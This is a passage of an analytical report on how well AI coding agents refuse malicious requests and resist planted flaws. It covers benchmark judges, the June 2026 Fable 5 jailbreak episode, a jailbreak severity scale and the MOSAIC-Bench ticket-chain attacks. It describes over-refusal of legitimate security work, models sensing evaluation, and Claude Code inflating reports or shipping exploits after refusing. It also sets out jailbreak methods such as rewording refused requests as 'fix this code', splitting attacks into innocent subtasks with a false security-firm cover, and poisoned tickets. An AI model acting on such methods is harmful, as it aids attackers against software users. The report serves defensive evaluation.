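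Agreement between AI judges would not prove them right either, since they may make the same mistakes. Young and Moody point to a study in which GPT-4's ratings of conversation safety correlated with human ratings at only 0.59. In another paper, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), they add that the median human rater in that study reached only 0.51. A test therefore needs several human raters, because people are an imperfect standard too.

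*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced MalwareBench, the benchmark in which the effect of the judge is easiest to see. Experts on the team wrote 320 requests for malicious software, covering 29 functions such as information theft and denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working). The researchers tested 29 models, most from 2024 or earlier. On average, the models refused 60.93% of the original requests, but only 39.92% after the researchers rewrote each one with eleven adversarial methods, making 3,520 prompts in all. None of the models is close to the current state of the art, so these figures are now of historical interest.

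Three AI judges labelled the answers, with very different results. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge counted as refusals.

| Model under test | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 76.08% | 79.20% | 76.59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.30% | 68.72% | 56.73% |
| CodeGen-Multi (350 million parameters) | 42.95% | 81.19% | 39.57% |
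| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.00% | 50.09% | 25.54% |
| Average of all 29 models | 45.05% | 63.20% | 40.68% |

The choice of judge changes the average refusal rate by more than 22 points, which exceeds the 21-point fall the paper attributes to adversarial prompting. It also changes the ranking of models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the tiny CodeGen-Multi refused more often than o1-preview, but with either of the other two judges, its refusal rate was more than 30 points lower than o1-preview's.

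CodeGen-Multi is an old and very small model, so many of its "refusals" were probably incoherent answers. This fits the "passive defense" that Li and colleagues describe in smaller models. They also compared the judges with three human experts on 300 answers. The false negative rate was 24.67% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.33% for GPT-4o and 3.00% for Llama 3.3. A false negative here seems to be an answer that the judge counted as a refusal but the experts did not, which would explain GPT-4o-mini's high figures.

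The paper also gives separate refusal rates under adversarial prompting for code-generation models (51.50%) and general models (41.47%). An average over all the models can't be lower than both group averages, so the headline figure of 39.92% must come from a different calculation. This leaves the size of the effect unclear, though its direction is clear enough.

### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

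Many test sets mix requests for working malware with requests for information about malware, without labeling which is which. A user could run a working keystroke recorder at once, but would still have to turn an explanation of how such recorders operate into a program.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, sorted 6,675 prompts from eight sets into requests for code and requests for knowledge. Five AI models from different companies acted as judges, and the majority label decided each prompt's category. They classed 4,748 prompts as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge, while four had no majority. At least four judges agreed on 95.0% of the prompts, and kappa was 0.767 on the prompts that all five had labelled. One judge produced no label for 123 prompts because the service hosting it blocked them under its content policy.

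These labels describe the requests, not any model's answers, so the work does not supply the missing agreement statistics for refusals, but it does show how much the sets differ.

Young and Moody regard the distinction as real because an earlier panel had given the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts that both panels saw. They say the panels had no judge in common, but they list Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next as a judge on both. Both panels also used identical instructions with the same eight examples, which would tend to make their labels similar. The high agreement is good evidence that other researchers could repeat the procedure, but weaker evidence that people would label the prompts the same way.

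In an unpublished test of thirteen models specialised for programming, Young and Moody found that the models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap between each model's two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Other researchers can't check that range until the test is public, and it may not apply to the general models inside today's leading products.

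With such a gap, a model's published refusal rate depends on how many of the prompts ask for code. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 40% of requests for code. If one fifth of the prompts ask for code, its overall rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 95% = 84%. If four fifths ask for code, the same model's rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%.

A second model that refuses 70% of knowledge requests and 65% of code requests would score 69% on the first set and 66% on the second. It would look worse than the first model on one set and better on the other. For a company worried about a model writing working malware, the second model is the safer choice, whichever set its vendor used.

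Real sets differ by even more than this. The next table applies the first invented model to the mixtures that the five judges found.

| Prompt set | Share that asks for code | Overall refusal rate of the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 24% | 82% |
| CySecBench (filtered part) | 39% | 74% |
| JailbreakBench (coding part, ten prompts) | 60% | 62% |
| ASTRA | 99.9% | 40% |
| RMCBench, MalwareBench and RedCode | 100% | 40% |

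The remaining set, Scam2Prompt, consists of innocent-looking requests that a model has no obvious reason to refuse, so a refusal rate on it would mean little. The CySecBench figure covers 1,820 prompts that an earlier filter selected because they were phrased as requests for code, but the judges decided that most of them asked for knowledge rather than code.

### What current products refuse

The models in today's coding products refuse plainly malicious requests much more often than the averages from 2024 suggest. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) reports that four models available in GitHub Copilot refused nearly all of 204 harmful prompts, some of them not about code, when researchers submitted them directly. A model that refuses a direct request may still do the harmful work during a longer programming task, according to the same paper.

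Anthropic tests its models on malicious requests to coding agents before release. It reports in the September 2026 system card that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models did, while helping with harmless and dual-use security work. But the model did somewhat worse than its recent predecessors on single harmful messages across all policy areas. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding safety tests.

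Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on security-related tests in Claude Code, but also refused more legitimate ones.

The Mythos results do not include the effect of Fable's stricter classifiers, so a test of Fable should find fewer successful attacks. SC Media reports Anthropic's results for Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026. Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task in tests that did not try to evade them. In a harder test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again after a block. It succeeded in 5.4% of cases against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

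Anthropic cautioned that most tasks in the harder test were simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. It had not yet seen anyone defeat the production safeguards on more complex and realistic tasks. The 5.4% could be too high or too low as a guide to real attacks, because simple tasks give the classifiers less to notice but also leave the attacker less to do.

A product that blocks all of *n* independent attempts in the easier test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 blocked attempts, the upper limit is 1%. At that rate, 100 of every 10,000 similar requests would get through. The limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and real attackers try to evade safeguards.

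Fallback makes refusals harder to count, because a judge who reads only the final text could mistake an answer from Opus 4.8 for compliance by Fable. The testing company Vals AI had the same problem when it measured Fable 5's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the company published one set of scores that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused almost 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, so a high refusal rate on security topics can include a lot of over-refusal. What matters to an attacker is whether any model in the product did the work, so a useful refusal test would report how often Fable refused and, separately, how often the user got harmful code anyway.

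The consequences of each failure to refuse are also growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections for that reason. If such a model complies with one malicious request in a thousand, it may do more damage than a 2024 model that complied with half of them, so refusal rates are a poor way to compare the danger of different generations of models.

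OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI added in September that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because a model may recognise when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The same doubt applies to refusal tests, perhaps more strongly, because a bare request for ransomware, with no project around it, looks very much like a test.

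### Requests that do not state their purpose

Most of the older test sets consist of openly malicious requests, which are the easiest to refuse. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*. They divided cybersecurity into a hierarchy of topics and generated about 2,200 requests that would have harmful results but whose wording doesn't reveal this. A group of AI judges checked each request for both properties.

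The team ran nine models in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. The models presumably had the same tools and standing instructions, which makes their results easier to compare than results from different frameworks. The agents behaved much more safely in some areas of cybersecurity than in others, so an average over a few familiar types of malware could hide serious weaknesses elsewhere. This makes the thin coverage of supply-chain attacks in the older sets more worrying.

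Xu and colleagues then compared having the agent decide whether to refuse based on the prompt alone with having a guardrail check each step as the agent works. Checking each step detected significantly more harmful cases but still missed a substantial number.

This makes sense because a prompt describes what the user wants in general terms, while the agent's actions show which files it will change and where it will send the data. A step-by-step check can also stop the work before it is complete, but it may have to wait for the agent to do something revealing, and by then some harm may already have happened.

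The researchers also tried a less resource-intensive method, which they call dry-run simulation. Before executing anything, the model works through the steps it would take and their likely consequences. This recovered a meaningful part of the improvement from step-by-step checks, which suggests that some failures at the prompt stage happen because the model does not think far enough ahead, rather than because necessary information is missing.

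More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent. A harmless task with 50 steps then has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of being interrupted at least once. Vendors would have to make each check far more accurate than a single check on the prompt would need to be, or let the agent continue after a brief review.

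These requests are also hard to judge because an honest programmer might send very similar ones. The AI judges at Purdue confirmed that the requests could cause harm, but many useful programs can also cause harm. To find out whether step-by-step checks distinguish attackers from honest users, researchers would need to run the checks on a matching set of legitimate tasks and count those refusals too.

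### What compliance proves when nobody runs the code

Judges usually decide whether an answer complies by reading the code, without running it. MalwareBench, for example, grades answers that are not refusals on a four-point scale, where the top grade is for a detailed, harmful description with well-developed code that accurately does what the user asked. An AI judge assigns the grade by reading the answer, so a convincing program with a fatal error could receive the top grade.

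JAWS-Bench is more demanding because its judges check in turn whether the agent complied, whether the attack succeeded, whether the code is free of syntax errors and whether it runs. On the text-only prompts, the agents accepted 61% of the requests but produced code that ran from start to finish for only 27%, so more than half of the accepted requests did not yield code that worked as delivered.

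Malicious code that fails to run can still be dangerous. It may fail because of a missing package or a mistyped name, which a competent user could fix in minutes, and current agents routinely read error messages and fix their own mistakes. Code that runs without an error may still do no damage, for example because it looks for a file that does not exist on the victim's machine or because ordinary antivirus software stops it.

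RedCode uses two other kinds of evidence. For risky operations, it runs the agent's code in an isolated environment and checks the effects with fixed scripts. For requests to write harmful software, it checks whether the code is detected by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Detection shows that a file resembles known malware, but it doesn't show that the program works. Malware that escaped every scanner would also be more dangerous, yet it would look safer in the results.

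Compliance with a malicious request is good evidence that a guardrail failed, even if nobody runs the code, because the model should have declined regardless of how good its answer was. It is much weaker evidence that the user got working malicious code. Refusals can also be misleading. In some MobileCybench runs, Claude Code refused but still submitted a working exploit, and a judge who read only the final message would have counted those runs as safe.

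## What an attacker gains when a coding tool complies

A malicious program that works may still give an attacker very little. Someone who persuades a coding agent to write a keystroke recorder, for example, could have downloaded one instead. On route A, where the user is malicious, a refusal gap adds risk only to the extent that the tool lets the attacker do more than other tools already allow. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a case that depended on this counterfactual test, and one of the most capable coding models went offline for almost three weeks.

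### Measuring the gain

Linder and colleagues estimate what an answer is worth to an attacker from how much it raises an attack's chance of success and how much harm the attack would do. That increase depends on how much of the work the model does and how much expertise the attacker would have needed to do it alone. An answer that takes little expertise may give the attacker no more help than an internet search.

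That estimate covers one request at a time. Over a whole campaign, the number of attacks matters too:

added harm = (*n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀) × *H*

*n* is the number of attacks, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *H* is the harm from each success. The subscript 1 means the tool complies, and 0 means it refuses and the attacker uses the next best option. The figures in this table are invented.

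| What the tool provides | If it refuses | If it complies | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of an existing program | 10 attacks at 5% | 10 attacks at 5% | 0 |
| A better program | 10 attacks at 5% | 10 attacks at 30% | 2.5 |
| Cheaper labour | 10 attacks at 5% | 100 attacks at 4% | 3.5 |

Cheaper labour makes each attack slightly less likely to succeed, but the expected number of successes still rises from 0.5 to 4. Anyone who checked only whether another tool could write the same code would miss this increase.

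What the attacker would do after a refusal is the hardest thing to know. A professional has colleagues and collections of ready-made exploits, while a jealous former partner may have only a search engine. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, still left open how to set the baseline for such comparisons. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, so a modest gain for a very capable group could matter more than a large gain for many amateurs.

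### A request to fix some code

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two differ only in Fable's stronger safeguards, as do the later 5.1 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden work.

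The safeguards could still be bypassed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the British institute had developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, describes a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic shared the report with her. The researchers took open-source code with published flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security issues. Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and in several manual steps turned its output into scripts that test the patches.

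Anthropic's account of the same work is slightly more worrying: it says Fable identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The two accounts are compatible, because a script that tests a repair, like the one the online shop's developer wanted, often has to attempt the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Moussouris also acknowledged that the test scripts could become proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack is possible.

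### The order of 12 June

Amazon took its findings to administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. on Friday.

The two sides give different accounts of the hours in between. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

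A letter in the late afternoon imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

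Officials say they spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to act. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that they asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also said the government issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

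Sacks also argued that a jailbreak that let people operate Mythos could hardly be anything but serious, since Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation (New Kerala, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done this analysis itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

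There was one report of actual misuse. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what the evidence was, according to Nolan. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### Whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new

In its main defence, Anthropic applied the counterfactual test by giving the same tasks to less capable models. Many of them also found the flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. All eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from these particular results.

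This is good evidence of what Fable produced for Amazon, but weaker evidence of what else the technique could have produced. Some of the flaws were already public, and the planted ones may have been easy to find. If the researchers had asked Fable to fix code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can detect, Fable might have revealed that flaw too. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards had been blocking as a precaution. Sacks's argument makes more sense as a worry about the abilities behind the safeguards than as a claim about the output in the report. Testing the technique on code with harder-to-find flaws would have addressed that worry directly.

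Moussouris objected to the demand for a fix. In Luta Security's analysis, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and no developer could block them without making the model worse at repairing software. The classifier that Anthropic added partly supports this. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes the extra false alarms in everyday coding. The 99% applies to one known technique, and a blocked attacker can reword the request.

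The government lifted its restrictions in stages. In a letter of 26 June, it cited "significant progress" in its talks with the company and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests that officials thought the risk had fallen, not that they had misjudged it earlier. Fable returned on 1 July.

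Meanwhile, defenders lost access to both models, including the vetted organisations that had used Mythos to secure their own software. The suspension was also a case of route D, in which a safeguard hinders repairs, although here the government imposed the safeguard on everyone at once.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Jailbreaks will probably always exist. CNAS reports that the British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Companies and governments therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent, but as of June they had not agreed on one.

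When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors use it to score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | The output is at an expert's level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
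| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can't lower the level, but they can raise it, for example if a jailbreak has uncovered a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already teach as an example of CJS-0.

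If capability gain is zero under the counterfactual test, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a package that many Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021.

| | December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw | Today |
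|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| The other three axes | Added to the score | Not counted |
| Room to raise the level | Yes, as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software | No reason to |
| Result | A serious jailbreak, at a level that depends on the other axes | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing at both dates, and only the baseline has moved.

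Anthropic's evidence would also put Amazon's finding at CJS-0. But if an assessor had decided that Fable gave attackers even slightly more than GPT-5.5 did, the other axes would have counted too. A three-word request already published in the press would score very high for discoverability. On this scale, a small disagreement about capability gain can therefore become a large one about severity, which is roughly the disagreement Anthropic had with the government.

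With a moving baseline, two companies whose models both comply with a dangerous request can each point to the other's model and score their own gap at zero. Each would be right that fixing its own model alone would achieve little, but attackers would be worse off if both models refused. The test measures what one product adds to the tools already available, so it can't show whether the risk from those tools is acceptable. Each new model that complies also lowers the score of the next.

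CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency assess jailbreaks by reproducing each reported one and trying it on models across the industry. CNAS's proposed criteria also include whether a capability was already available. They add whether the technique works only for a single message or also during long agent tasks, which Anthropic's scale does not cover.

Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies it rates. It also criticises the draft for ignoring where a model is deployed, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls live systems. Deployment matters less on route A, where attackers choose their own targets and supply their own tools, than when someone hijacks an agent inside a company.

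### Attackers who used a coding agent

In the best-known real case, the coding tool saved the attackers labour rather than giving them better attack tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

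Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The AI sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its output.

The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, which suggests that few individual steps would have scored highly for capability gain. Claude Code's contribution was the labour of running those tools against many organisations at once. A scale that compares outputs is poorly suited to measuring this kind of gain, although Mitchell says Anthropic's draft counts a jailbreak as severe if it greatly reduces the time or resources an attack needs.

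Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002 as proof that real harm can result when a model fails to refuse. That seems right, but it doesn't show that stricter refusals would have prevented the harm. Many of the requests must have resembled a penetration tester's daily work, and a model that refused them all would have refused legitimate work for many honest customers. Checks on whole accounts are more likely to catch an operation split into small tasks, and Linder and colleagues accept that companies also need such controls.

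The case also doesn't show how many of the break-ins would have happened without Claude Code. State-backed hackers were breaking into companies long before coding agents existed, and this group could presumably have hired more people or used another model. Claude Code may have saved the group months of work or only increased its activity.

A malicious package would connect a refusal gap to the software supply chain more directly. Suppose an attacker asks a coding agent for a package that formats dates and quietly steals passwords, then publishes it on npm. If the package did harm, it would be hard to prove that a refusal gap was responsible. Chatty comments and a polished description may suggest that an AI wrote the package, but they don't identify the model or show that anyone had to get past a guardrail. The provider's records could settle both points if the attacker used a hosted product.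 Even then, the attacker might have managed without the tool, because code that copies a password file and sends it somewhere can be very short. It is harder to persuade people to install the package, which takes useful features, convincing documentation and perhaps a hundred variations on the name. A coding agent would have little reason to refuse to help with any of these. Refusing to write the few malicious lines would still be right, but it might not delay the attacker for long.

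### Models that no longer refuse

An attacker can also look for a model that doesn't refuse. People can remove the refusals from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, but *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) found that this unlocks only abilities the model already has.

Some critics conclude that refusals in commercial products are pointless. Luta Security's article makes a related argument against the export controls, which could not restrict foreign or open-weight models. Moussouris expected many of those models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

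The argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models can already do well. If such a model can write competent ransomware, an experienced criminal loses little when Claude or GPT refuses. For those tasks, a commercial product's refusal rate is a better measure of whether the product follows its own policy than of how much ransomware there will be.

Refusals in the leading commercial models hinder attackers much more when only those models have the abilities the attackers need. If an open-weight model can't find a subtle flaw in a web server, removing its refusals won't help. Until open-weight models catch up, the guardrails on the leading products are one of the main things that keep those abilities from attackers. Even if that takes only a few months, defenders with early access can use the time to find and patch flaws that attackers would otherwise find later. Each more capable generation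 of commercial models opens a new gap, so the benefit doesn't end when one model's abilities become common.

Attackers also differ in how much effort they will make. A state-backed group can run its own models on its own hardware. Someone who wants an app to spy on a former partner may not know how to do that, and might give up after a refusal or two or buy a finished app instead. A refusal rate doesn't measure how many attackers there are of each kind.

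Another advantage of hosted products over downloaded models is that the provider can see what its customers do. Anthropic could discover GTG-1002 only because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run an altered model on its own computers, no provider would have had records to examine or accounts to close. This gives companies a reason not to rely on refusals alone, and perhaps a reason to worry that refusing too much will drive suspicious users to models no provider can monitor.

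## Harmful changes hidden in ordinary-looking work

The online shop's coding agent turns tickets and bug reports into code, so an attacker can put a flaw into the shop's software just by influencing what the agent reads, without a jailbreak or even an account with an AI company. This is route B, in which the user is honest and a third party supplies the harmful part. Tests of openly malicious requests are a poor guide to this route, because the agent may never see anything its vendor's policy tells it to refuse.

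The agent may write a flaw into the software, or it may do something harmful while it works, such as sending a password to an outside server. A sandbox can limit the damage from a harmful command, but it doesn't protect against flawed code, because the team will use the finished code outside the sandbox.

### Three ordinary tickets

The most thorough test of planted flaws is *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), from the University of Haifa. Its attacker can add tickets to a team's list of pending work, and could be a malicious employee or someone who has taken over a product manager's account. The attacker only files tickets and never mentions an attack to the agent.

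The benchmark has 199 chains of three tickets each. Every ticket reads like normal product work, and the flaw appears only once all three changes are in place. The chains cover ten web applications, five programming languages and 31 CWE types. In one chain, the changes let any logged-in user store arbitrary data in their own account record, which could give that user extra powers if other code later uses the record without checking it.

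Steinberg and Gal test for harm by attacking the running application. Each chain comes with a program that tries an exploit and reports whether it worked. They kept a chain only if the exploit failed after the first and second tickets of a reference solution and succeeded after the third. They also repeated 100 of the successful attacks on the agents' code and confirmed all of them by hand. This is much firmer evidence than an AI judge's reading of the code, which many refusal tests rely on.

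Nine agents each worked through the 199 chains. They handled every ticket in a new session, with no memory of earlier tickets but with access to the code already written for them. Many teams that assign tickets to agents work this way. The share of chains that left an exploitable application ranged from 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 85.9% for GPT 5.3, with a median of about 65%. The agents refused two of the nearly 5,400 tickets they received in total, both in the same chain.

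A refusal policy strict enough to block these tickets would also block a great deal of normal product work. Almost all the safe outcomes came from agents that carried out the tickets more carefully. GPT 5.4, for example, produced a secure application in 76 of the 199 chains.

An honest product manager could write the same three tickets by accident. The flaw would then belong to route C, where an honest request gets insecure code. The agent can't tell the two cases apart, but it doesn't need to, because it should write the feature safely in both.

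### The same change in a single request

Steinberg and Gal also combined the three tickets of a chain into one request and gave it to four of the agents. The table shows how often each agent produced an exploitable application. In the middle column, the agent received the tickets separately but in one conversation.

| Agent | Three separate sessions | One continuous conversation | One direct request |
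|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 86% | 63% | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 62% | 60% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 43% | 2% |

The Claude models avoided the flaw by refusing 78–89% of the direct requests, while the GPT models, running in Codex, mostly accepted the work and wrote a safer version than the request described. The second response is more useful to an honest programmer because it delivers the feature without the flaw.

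The direct test was probably smaller than the main one. Its rates (0%, 1.9%, 9.3% and 20.4%) don't correspond to whole numbers of chains out of 199, but they all fit a sample of 54. If the sample was that small, Sonnet's 0% rate is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. This matters little because the gap between the first and last columns is so large.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Only a minor part of it comes from agents forgetting the earlier tickets and so missing the flaw. Steinberg and Gal write that keeping the tickets in one conversation closes only about half the gap, and their figures for these four agents imply even less, from about 4% for GPT 5.4 to 35% for GPT 5.3.

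The wording of the direct requests may explain more of it. Steinberg and Gal describe them as ordinary tickets that state the code change wanted and how the application should behave afterwards. But when that behaviour is itself a security hole, a full description reveals it. In the refusals the paper quotes, Claude objects that the user is deliberately asking for a vulnerability. The models seem able to recognise many of these flaws when they are described in one place, but much less able to notice them building up in code.

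### Reviewers who look for an attack

The agent's code still has to pass review before it is merged. Steinberg and Gal gave the combined changes from each chain to ten AI reviewers and counted how often they approved code with a confirmed flaw. When told to do a normal review and shown only the diff, the reviewers approved an average of 24.8% of the flawed changes. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, approved 9.5%, and a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 approved 38.2%. Access to the whole codebase lowered the average to 16.4%.

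The researchers also changed the instructions for five reviewers, telling the model to act as a penetration tester, try to work out an exploit, and reject the change if it found one.

| Reviewer | Normal review, diff only | Normal review, whole codebase | Looking for an attack, diff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
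| Gemma 4 (a small open-weight model) | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |

*Share of confirmed flaws that each reviewer approved.*

The new instructions helped every reviewer. With them, Gemma outperformed much larger models doing a normal review. GPT 5.4 gained the least, and it did better with the whole codebase than with the new instructions.

GPT 5.4 left an exploitable application in 123 of the 199 chains. At these rates, an average reviewer doing a normal review would approve about 30 of those (123 × 24.8%). A reviewer looking for an attack would approve between about 4 (at 3.0%) and 22 (at 17.6%). These estimates are rough because the reviewers judged reference solutions, which may differ from the code GPT 5.4 wrote.

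Thirty out of 199 is about 15%, and a malicious employee can improve those odds by filing more than one set of tickets. If each set had an independent 15% chance of getting through, five sets would give a 56% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.85⁵). At 2%, the rate for the best attack-minded reviewer, the chance would be about 10%.

Reviewers in practice may do worse than this, since the reviewers in the test saw all three changes together. A team normally reviews one pull request per ticket, and the first two changes in these chains leave nothing to exploit. A reviewer who sees only the third has to know what the first two did to recognize the vulnerability. Teams could have a reviewer periodically examine everything that has changed in a sensitive part of the code.

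Attack-minded review also produces false alarms. Steinberg and Gal ran the Gemma reviewer on 608 pull requests that popular open-source projects had merged, and it rejected 28 of them, or 4.6%. At that rate, a team with 1,000 pull requests a month would have to sort through about 46 false alarms, possibly without finding a real attack. The rate varied from zero in two projects to 12% in another. Steinberg and Gal give no false alarm rates for the larger models, so Sonnet's 3.0% may have come with more rejections of good code.

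The paper recommends combining reviewers from different companies because their models have different blind spots. The Codex models tended to miss weak login settings, while the Claude models tended to miss private data leaking out with ordinary records. According to the paper, a Codex reviewer and a Claude reviewer together would catch all 199 chains. That can't apply to normal review, because the paper's opening example got past all four Claude and Codex reviewers.

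Ordinary static analysis is a weaker check on these flaws. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, found a security problem in 87 of the 199 finished chains. It did well on chains where untrusted input flows into a dangerous command, but it missed all eight that depended on the timing of two operations and eight of the nine that gave users extra privileges.

These percentages don't measure how often real tickets lead to flaws, because the researchers started with about 400 candidate chains and kept only those that worked reliably, were plausible and differed from one another. They also used AI reviewers with normal instructions to help select the chains, which probably makes normal review look worse than it would on other attacks. The lower rates may be too optimistic, because an attacker who expected an attack-minded reviewer could choose tickets to get past it. The benchmark covered only web applications,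 and its agents were a generation or more behind today's. Within those limits, it is good evidence that an agent that rarely complies with open requests for a flaw can still build the same flaw in stages.

### Bug reports that lead to unsafe repairs

Few outsiders can write tickets for a company's developers, but anyone can report a bug to a public open-source project. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether misleading advice in a bug report could get an agent to add a vulnerability while fixing the bug. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects, and combined four models with three agent frameworks.

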